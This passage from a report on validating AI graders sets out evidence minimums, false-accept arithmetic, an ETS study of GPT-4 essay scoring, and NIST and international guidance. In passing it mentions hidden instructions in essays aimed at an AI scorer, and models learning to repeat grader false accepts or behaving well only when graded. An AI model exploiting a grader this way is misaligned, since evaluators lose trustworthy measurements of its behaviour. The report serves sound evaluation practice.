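A developer who only wants to choose between two drafts of a prompt would not need the full file. The minimums in the table are suggestions for where to concentrate. They are inferences, and no standards body has adopted them.

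| Use | Error to worry about most | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing drafts | Choosing the worse draft | Correct choices on pairs whose order is known, shown in both orders |
| Ranking models | Error rates that differ between models | A random labelled sample from each model, and an interval for each difference |
| Reward in training | False accepts that the model can learn to repeat | Attacks before training, then frequent rechecks by people and unrelated graders |
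| Release decision | Passing a dangerous answer | Hundreds of bad answers across topics, human reading of a random sample, and outside review |

Zhu's grader, with 10.4% false accepts, may be good enough for comparing drafts. For a release decision, the company must start from the harm it is willing to risk. Suppose it will tolerate one missing warning in every 1,000 items that pass. If 22% of all items lack the warning, the false-accept rate would have to be below about 0.35%, roughly a thirtieth of the rate for Zhu's grader. Showing that a grader meets that limit would take a test on about 860 items that lack the warning, even if the grader made no false accepts.

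If the medicine system improved, the grader could meet a looser standard. If only 2% of the items were missing, a false-accept rate of 4.9% would be low enough, and the grader could establish that rate by judging about 60 bad items without an error. But the company would have to find those 60 among the better system's mistakes, which may be harder to recognise than the old system's.

### What researchers and governments have published

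The closest thing to a complete file comes from ETS, where Casabianca and colleagues list the evidence needed for scores from humans, older engines and generative AI. They require the most evidence for generative AI because nobody can trace its scores to features that people chose. Besides agreement with human raters, they want the reasons for choosing the model and prompt, repeated scoring over time, expert review of the model's explanations, and whatever the user can learn about the model's training data.

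They then filled in the list for GPT-4, using 14 writing questions from the GRE, the TOEFL and Praxis, a test for prospective teachers. GPT-4 agreed with human raters less than e-rater did on all three tests:

| Test | QWK: GPT-4 and human | QWK: e-rater and human |
|---|---|---|
| GRE | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Experts judged GPT-4's stated reasons accurate for 65% of the answers they reviewed. The researchers had not repeated the scoring at a later date or compared the scores with outside measures, and the sample was too small to compare groups of candidates. They also had not tested for hidden instructions in the essays, reasoning that candidates who expected humans and e-rater to score them would not have tried any. That reasoning was fair for old essays, but it would not hold once candidates knew that GPT-4 was scoring them.

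Casabianca and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify using GPT-4 alone to score these tests. On a small set of TOEFL answers, GPT-4's scores correlated with a second human's at 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the first human's, but the researchers noted that this did not show GPT-4 agreed for the right reasons. A 2024 result for GPT-4 is a poor guide to newer models. The empty entries are the more useful part of the example, because the researchers could see from each one which study to do next.

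Zhu's proposal is much shorter, with four lines for a public report. Three of them keep readers from mistaking a reliability coefficient for the grader's accuracy. For instance, a developer would print each coefficient next to the value that perfect verdicts would produce on the same answers. The fourth line gives the false-accept and false-reject rates, overall and for each checklist item. The four lines would fit in a model's release notes, but they don't cover attacks, independence or version changes.

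Official guidance is newer and more general. The International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, completed its first best-practice document in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document says evaluators should validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, check the grader for bias, and use the same grader and rubric for every model they compare. Its passage on validation gives no sample size or minimum accuracy. It also does not cover deliberate attacks, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results, so it is least helpful for deciding whether to release a model.

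According to the same document, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means the results hold outside the test. If an AI grader produced an evaluation's scores, the developer could use most of the ten entries to argue that the evaluation meets these requirements.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked mainly through drafts and voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft called AI 800-2, and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network's July document still linked to that draft. A companion NIST publication, AI 800-3, uses 22 language models and three benchmarks to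 demonstrate statistical models for the uncertainty in benchmark results. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment until 22 February. Uplift is how much an AI system improves people's ability to do a task.

NIST's older risk framework, from 2023, could fill a gap in the statistical proposals by having organisations decide who is accountable for each risk. This is partly why Burstein and LaFlair want test makers to combine it with validity arguments.

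### Cost, speed and false assurance

Casabianca and colleagues accept that expert reviews and other checks could make an off-the-shelf model less of a bargain than its users hope. The cost of these checks depends on the task. If a pharmacist needs two minutes per item, checking 1,730 items takes about 58 hours, which is affordable for a product that will advise the public about medicines. If a specialist must judge a long proof or program for each label, the same number of labels could be too expensive. The developer should then narrow the grader's use or rely on computer-checked proofs where possible, instead of assuming that the grader works.

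Much of a validation file can remain useful after the model is replaced, which weakens the objection that a model may be obsolete before anyone finishes its file. Fiedler points out that when the grader changes, a developer can run the new one on the existing labelled answers without any new human work. A change in the graded system takes more work, because the new system's errors may be harder to spot and the old labels don't cover them. But a quick check on 100 bad answers from the new system would usually detect a rise in false accepts from 10% to 20%. The developer could keep using the grader for low-risk comparisons while collecting the rest of the evidence.

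False assurance is harder to prevent. A long file of respectable statistics might persuade managers to rely on a grader they would otherwise have doubted. The people who compile the file choose the tests, and they may also want the release to go ahead. ETS could easily reject GPT-4 because it already had a better engine, but a company with a launch date and no other grader would find it much harder to reject the one it has.

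The company can limit this danger by writing down, before testing, which results would stop it from using the grader, and by leaving untested entries visibly blank. The file should expire on a set date, or sooner if the grader, the graded system or the use changes. An outside reviewer should be able to withhold approval. These steps would not reveal a model that behaves well only because it has learned what the grader rewards, so the company would also need evidence of how the model behaves when it is not being graded.
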